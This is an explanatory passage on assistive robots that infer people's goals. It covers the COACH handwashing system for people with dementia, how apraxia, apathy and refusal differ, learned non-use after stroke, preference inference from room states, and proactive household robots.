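A feeding robot has to interpret pauses between bites. Dementia makes similar pauses common in many other tasks, even ones a person has done every day for decades. A research group in Toronto built COACH to help people with dementia wash their hands. COACH, which has no arm, follows the person's hands and the towel with a camera above the sink and gives prompts through a loudspeaker and a screen when the person seems to need them.

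### How COACH interpreted a pause

Hoey, Poupart and colleagues (2009), in *Automated Handwashing Assistance For Persons With Dementia Using Video*, describe the version that the group tried in a care facility. It uses a partially observable Markov decision process, like the assistance game, so it keeps probabilities for things it can't see. These include:

- the stage of the task, defined by whether the hands are dirty, soapy or clean, whether they are wet, and whether the water is on
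- what the person is doing, such as using the soap or drying her hands
- her awareness, meaning whether she knows what she is doing at the moment
- her responsiveness, meaning which kind of prompt she responds to, if any
- her level of dementia, which the system goes on estimating from one day to the next

The system has only three kinds of evidence. A camera shows where the hands and towel are. A timer runs out if the person goes a long time without changing what she is doing. After a caregiver has stepped in, someone enters the stage the task has reached.

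At each step, COACH can wait, prompt the person or call the caregiver. Prompts range from a short spoken instruction, to a more detailed one, to a video of the action. Boger, Poupart and colleagues describe an earlier model in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Task Assistance for Persons with Dementia*. It gave 300 points for finished handwashing and 3 for each new step, and subtracted 4, 5 or 7 points for a prompt, depending on its detail. The later version also gives a large reward for finishing. It penalizes prompts more heavily if the person is aware of what she is doing, because prompts can make her feel less independent.

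The designers chose the goal, so neither version has to infer it. The reward is for clean hands, whether or not the person wants to wash them.

The model allows for an abandoned step. If someone takes her hands off the tap, she may have turned the water on or given up trying. If COACH has just told her to use the soap, the model assigns a higher probability to her having given up, because the prompt may have drawn her away. But if she stands still until the timer runs out, the model treats this as evidence that she is less aware.

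One session shows the trouble with this. An 89-year-old woman turned on the water, rinsed her hands and began to dry them without using soap. After 31 seconds, COACH played its mildest soap prompt. She didn't respond, so the system shifted towards more detailed prompts and played the video at 49 seconds. She didn't respond to that either. COACH then classified her as unaware and unresponsive and called the caregiver, who pointed at the soap. The woman then used it.

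Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues (2008), in *The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing*, report that one woman often answered the soap prompt with "No thank you, I don't want to". COACH had no microphone, and its model had no state for someone who understands the prompt and declines, so it could not distinguish a polite refusal from a blank stare.

It isn't clear that she was refusing the soap, though. She used it when a person asked her to, so she may only have objected to taking instructions from a loudspeaker.

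### What happened in the trial

The researchers recruited eight people and analysed results from six, five with moderate dementia and one with severe. One of the other two had unrelated health problems, and the researchers withdrew the second because her aggressive behaviour worried them. Each participant was due to wash their hands once every weekday for eight weeks, in alternating two-week periods with and without COACH. Substitute decision makers gave written consent for the participants.

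The table shows averages per session. The task had five essential steps.

| Participant | Steps without caregiver's help, before → with COACH | Caregiver interactions, before → with COACH |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, 73 | 4.95 → 5.00 | 0.11 → 0 |
| Woman, 92 | 4.10 → 5.00 | 1.95 → 0 |
| Man, 81 | 3.60 → 4.53 | 4.10 → 1.33 |
| Woman, 87 | 5.00 → 5.00 | 0.15 → 0 |
| Woman, 89 | 4.57 → 5.00 | 2.05 → 1.94 |
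| Woman, 88 (severe dementia) | 0.38 → 1.33 | 15.19 → 15.56 |

("Before" covers both periods without COACH.) For the five people with moderate dementia, steps done without the caregiver rose by 11%, and interactions with her fell by 60% according to the paper's abstract or 66% according to one of its tables. The 92-year-old woman and the 81-year-old man account for more than nine-tenths of that fall. Two others hardly needed help to begin with. The figures for the 89-year-old are odd because they show her doing all five steps on her own but still needing the caregiver about twice a session.

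The prompts can explain only part of the improvement. Over roughly 120 sessions, COACH gave 147 prompts when someone needed one and 152 when nobody did. People completed the step after only 30 of the 147 needed prompts. Mihailidis and colleagues suggest that COACH also helped by giving people time. Participants sometimes carried on correctly after a pause of a few seconds, which is longer than most caregivers would wait.

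Some of the fall in interactions may also have come from the caregiver's absence. In the periods without COACH, she stayed with the participant and prompted whenever she thought it necessary, but in the periods with COACH, she left the room and came back only if the system called her or she was worried about the person. The researchers could have tested this with a third kind of session, in which the caregiver waited outside and COACH stayed silent.

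Wrong prompts also did some harm. Of the 152 wrong prompts, 107 told people to use the soap, and more than half of these came after they had finished washing. The designers had made the model drift slowly from "finished" back to "unwashed" so that it could recover from its mistakes, but this led it to wrongly prompt people who took a long time to dry their hands. One woman told the system to shut up. The 81-year-old man was the participant most likely to do as COACH said, so wrong prompts often sent him back to an earlier step, and the caregiver then had to reorient him.

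The model also estimated hidden mental states poorly. Hoey and colleagues intended the dementia level to measure how independently someone can wash their hands. The model placed five participants at the most impaired level and only the 81-year-old man at the middle one. But two of the five washed almost unaided, and the man needed more help than anyone except the woman with severe dementia. The estimates agreed better with scores on a standard memory and reasoning test.

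In simulation, the full model earned an average of 4.8 points per session, not significantly more than the 4.6 earned by simple hand-written rules. In the real sessions it earned 3.7, based on one observer's judgement of what each person was doing. Unlike most of the methods described so far, COACH has been tested with its intended users, but the tests took place in a washroom fitted out for research, with a technician next door, so they don't show how it would perform in somebody's home.

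### Forgetting, apraxia, apathy and refusal

When a person stops partway through a task, COACH's main explanation is that they have lost track of it. Dementia can cause someone to stop for at least two other reasons, and a person with dementia can also not want to do the task.

Apraxia is a loss of skilled, learned movement that isn't explained by weakness, loss of feeling or failure to understand. *Utility of testing for apraxia and associated features in dementia* distinguishes two main types that affect the limbs. People with ideomotor apraxia have difficulty miming learned actions such as brushing their teeth. People with ideational apraxia can't carry out the sequence of actions in an everyday task such as making tea. Someone with ideational apraxia may want clean hands and remember that she is washing them, but still be unable to put the steps together.

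Apathy is a loss of motivation and of goal-directed behaviour. *Unmet Needs in Pharmacological Treatment of Apathy in Alzheimer's Disease* cites studies that found it in 27% to 72% of people with Alzheimer's. *Prevalence, treatment, and neural correlates of apathy in different forms of dementia* describes an emotional form, one in which people have trouble making plans, and an "auto-activation" form. People with the auto-activation form can't start thoughts or actions by themselves but respond relatively well to outside prompting, so sitting still is especially poor evidence that they are indifferent.

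Each explanation calls for a different response. Someone who has forgotten the soap needs a reminder. Someone with apraxia may need a demonstration, or someone to guide her hand to the pump. Someone with apathy may need another person to start the task with her. If the person doesn't want to wash her hands, the helper should stop, or find out whether the water is too cold.

Her response to a reminder only partly separates these cases. All the figures in the table are invented, and the four explanations start out equally likely.

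| Why she stopped | Chance she does the step after a reminder | Probability if she does it | Probability if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgot | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Apraxia | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| Apathy | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Doesn't want to | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

If the reminder fails, apraxia and refusal are almost equally likely, but apraxia calls for more help and refusal for less. A system that responds to every ignored prompt with a more insistent one will suit people with apraxia but pester those who are refusing.

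Her next action can be more informative. Suppose she reaches for the soap pump and fumbles with it, which has a likelihood of 0.6 with apraxia, 0.05 with refusal and 0.1 with each other explanation. The probability of apraxia then rises to 0.81. If she instead says "no thank you", with a likelihood of 0.6 with refusal, 0.2 with apathy and 0.1 with each other explanation, the probability of refusal rises to 0.72. In this example, a microphone would therefore help COACH more than a better planner would. The probability of refusal shouldn't rise much further, because people also decline things to hide that they can't do them.

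According to *Utility of testing for apraxia and associated features in dementia*, apraxia is simple to test for at the bedside, but its value for distinguishing types of dementia is not well established. The definition of apraxia also excludes people whose trouble comes from not understanding, which is hard to rule out in moderate dementia.

One set of diagnostic criteria for apathy requires a reduction in goal-directed activity that lasts at least four weeks, so one unfinished handwash isn't enough to diagnose it. Poor performance on a movement task doesn't rule out apathy either. *Apathy and Depression Impact on Cognitive Decline* compared apathy linked to vascular disease with apathy in Parkinson's disease and mild cognitive impairment, and found that people with high levels of apathy did worse on tests that included planning movements and holding back impulses.

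Some help does not depend on knowing why a person fails to finish a task. A review, *Use of the physical environment to support everyday activities*, describes a study in which five people with dementia got picture guides, coloured cups, magnifying mirrors and a consistent layout for cleaning their teeth, and four became more independent. Other designers decide in advance which cause of failure to address. *The tool in the brain* describes CogWatch, a system then in development for patients with apraxia and related disorders, which would prompt them during tasks such as making tea.

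### An arm that could move but doesn't

Stroke can cause another misleading kind of inactivity. Soon after a stroke, a person's attempts to use the weak arm mostly fail, so she learns to manage with the other one. Some movement may return weeks later, but by then she has stopped trying. The psychologist Edward Taub called this learned non-use. He had seen something similar in monkeys, which stopped using a limb after surgeons cut its sensory nerves but used it again when he restrained the good one. Constraint-induced movement therapy applies the idea to people by restricting the good arm while they practise with the weak one.

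A robot can make the same mistake as the patient. Suppose it estimates her capability by counting her successes and failures, as in the shopping-list experiment, starting each count at one. It sees her succeed once in eight tries and estimates her chance of success at 0.2. A month later her true chance is 0.6, but she no longer tries, so the robot's estimate stays at 0.2.

The missing attempts are also weak evidence about what she wants. If a cup on her weak side stays untouched all day, she may not want a drink, or she may have learned not to reach that way. A robot that always fetches the cup gets her the drink but takes away a chance to find out that she can reach it herself. Whether this helps her depends on whether she would rather be brought the drink or practise reaching for it, and it would be reasonable to ask her.

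### What an untidy room reveals

In homes, a robot may not see any attempt, only the result of what people have or haven't done. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, proposes that a robot could learn from this result. In its example, an unbroken vase stands in the middle of a room. People have walked around it for a long time, which they probably wouldn't have done if they didn't care whether it broke. So the robot should go around it too, even though nobody mentioned the vase.

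In outline, the method is Bayes' rule with the room as the evidence:

P(preferences | room) ∝ P(preferences) × P(room | someone with those preferences has been acting in it)

To calculate the last term, the robot adds up the probabilities of the ways a person could have brought the room to its present state, using the noisy-choice model for each past action. Shah and his colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds.

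The same reasoning can go wrong with an undone chore. Suppose, in an invented example, that dishes have been in a woman's sink for three days. The chance of finding them there is 0.05 if she cares about clean dishes and can wash them, and 0.8 if she doesn't care. Starting from even odds, the robot concludes that the probability that she cares is only 0.06, and it leaves the dishes alone.

Now suppose she has apathy or a painful shoulder, and the chance of dirty dishes is 0.7 even if she cares. The probability that she cares is then 0.47, so the robot has learned almost nothing about whether she does. If it thinks she is equally likely to be able or unable to wash them, the probability is 0.32. As with the china mug on the top shelf, the robot's conclusion depends almost entirely on what it assumes she could have done.

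Signs of effort are safer evidence of what people want than signs of neglect. A vase stays whole if people just avoid it, while a made bed shows that somebody made it. But an unmade bed has many possible explanations. A half-finished chore may be the most useful clue. Three clean plates beside a full sink, for example, suggest that someone wanted the dishes done but that something stopped them.

### Household robots that predict what comes next

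In most household benchmarks, the robot observes more than activity at a sink. In Puig and colleagues' *Watch-And-Help* (2021), an assistant in a simulated home watches another agent complete a task once, then has to help it do the same task in a different home. *NOPA* (2023), by some of the same researchers, has no demonstration. A neural network proposes possible goals while the other agent is working, and the assistant weighs them by how well they explain the other agent's actions. In both, the simulated person is a planning program. It may look in the wrong cupboard because it doesn't know where everything is, but it doesn't forget its goal.

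Qin, Ban and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Human-Aware Robot Policies for Adaptive Assistance*, trained robots to feed, bathe and give drinks to simulated people, who differed in how much they minded spills and force. This simulated care has a similar limitation because the simulated people learned by reinforcement learning to get what they wanted, which made them cooperative partners with a clear aim.

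Two papers from September and October 2026 concern robots that help without being asked. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, measure such a robot against what would have happened without it:

benefit = change in the value of what gets done − change in the effort it takes

A robot can therefore be useful by finishing a task that would otherwise stay undone. Suppose clean dishes are worth 10 to the woman, but she leaves them because her shoulder hurts and washing them would take effort equivalent to 12. If a robot can wash them with almost no effort on her part, she gains about 10.

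Patel and Chernova describe two main approaches to robot assistance. Both can save people effort on things they already do, but neither is well suited to things they want done and can't manage. One approach learns a person's habits, predicts her next actions and performs them for her. If she never washes up, the robot predicts that she won't, so it doesn't wash up either. The other approach infers a goal from what she is doing now, so it can't infer one if she is just sitting in a chair.

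Patel and Chernova also argue that tests on fixed recordings make robots look better than they are, because a recorded person doesn't react to the robot. They used a large language model to simulate a person who reacts. In this test, earlier methods did far worse, and some created more work than they saved, while Patel and Chernova's method still did well. Their formal model includes hidden causes such as hunger and fatigue, but it assumes that a person gets as much value as possible for the least effort. It has no separate term for a forgotten step or a plan that can't work.

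Lee, Park and colleagues' October paper, *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (2026), describes a robot that serves one person at a desk. Once a second, a vision-language model (a language model that also takes in images) uses recent video frames to choose either no task or one of six, such as bringing the cereal or throwing away a used wipe. The model also uses a written memory of the person's routine, which lists the phases of the morning and what help suits each. Every evening, it reviews the day's video and revises the memory.

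Over five days, the delay before the model predicted the right task fell from about 5 seconds to about 1. Models without a memory mostly did nothing when the scene was ambiguous. The version with a memory was better at recognising when to help, but it also acted more often when it should have waited.

The experiment uses a breakfast routine in which each step leads to the next, so it doesn't test how the system handles mistakes. The memory could even turn a mistake into a rule. If the user absent-mindedly pours juice on his cereal one morning, the evening review might add a rule to bring juice, and he would have to correct it the next day.

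We also can't tell from this experiment whether a vision-language model can recognise a goal from a failed attempt. Matched pairs like Warneken and Tomasello's would test this. One clip could show a woman reaching for the cereal and accidentally knocking it out of reach, and the other could show her pushing it away on purpose. The objects end up in the same place, so a model that offers her the cereal both times has recognised that she is having breakfast but not that she refused the cereal in the second clip.

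### Wrong steps at work

Knowing what a worker is supposed to do is easier in factories and professional kitchens, because they usually have written instructions. A program can then compare the steps it detects with those instructions. Researchers have recorded people doing such tasks to train and test these programs. *Assembly101* (2022) shows people putting together and taking apart toy vehicles without fixed instructions, including their natural mistakes and corrections. *CaptainCook4D* (2023) shows people in real kitchens who either follow a recipe or depart from it and introduce errors.

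An error in this sense is a departure from the instructions, and detecting one doesn't explain why the step is missing. A cook who leaves out the salt may have forgotten it, or may know that the customer can't have any. Some of the errors in *CaptainCook4D* are also deliberate, so a program that learns to detect them hasn't learned to recognize a person who is trying to do the step correctly.

Error detection is harder to use when mistakes are rare. COACH missed 11% of the errors that people made, and wrongly prompted them in 26% of the cases where they were doing fine. About a fifth of its observations involved an error, so roughly half of its prompts were correct. If a trained assembly worker made a mistake in one step out of a hundred, only about one in thirty alarms from a system with the same error rates would be correct, and most workers would stop listening to it.

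Other research studies what workers prefer while the work is going well. In *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people assemble pizzas in a laboratory with a robot's help. Participants could press buttons to give the robot feedback, but busy people don't want to do this constantly, so the method also learns from what they do to the pizza. It assumes that the same preferences explain both their own actions and what they want from the robot, and it treats each action as a noisy choice among everything they could have done at that moment.

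In simulations, combining the two kinds of evidence gave better estimates of people's preferences than using only one, and the researchers saw a similar trend with real users.

This method still treats a slip as a choice. Suppose someone reaches for the olives when she meant to take the mushrooms, and the robot is inferring which she prefers, assuming a difference of one point either way. The slip favours olives by 2.7 to 1 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 to 1 at β = 10, both of which were included in the simulations. If the robot then brings more olives and she presses the button to object, her objection cancels the slip exactly, provided the robot uses the same β for both.

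The method also allows separate β values for actions and button presses, as Ghosal and colleagues recommend. A designer could therefore make one objection count for more than several slips by someone with unsteady hands.
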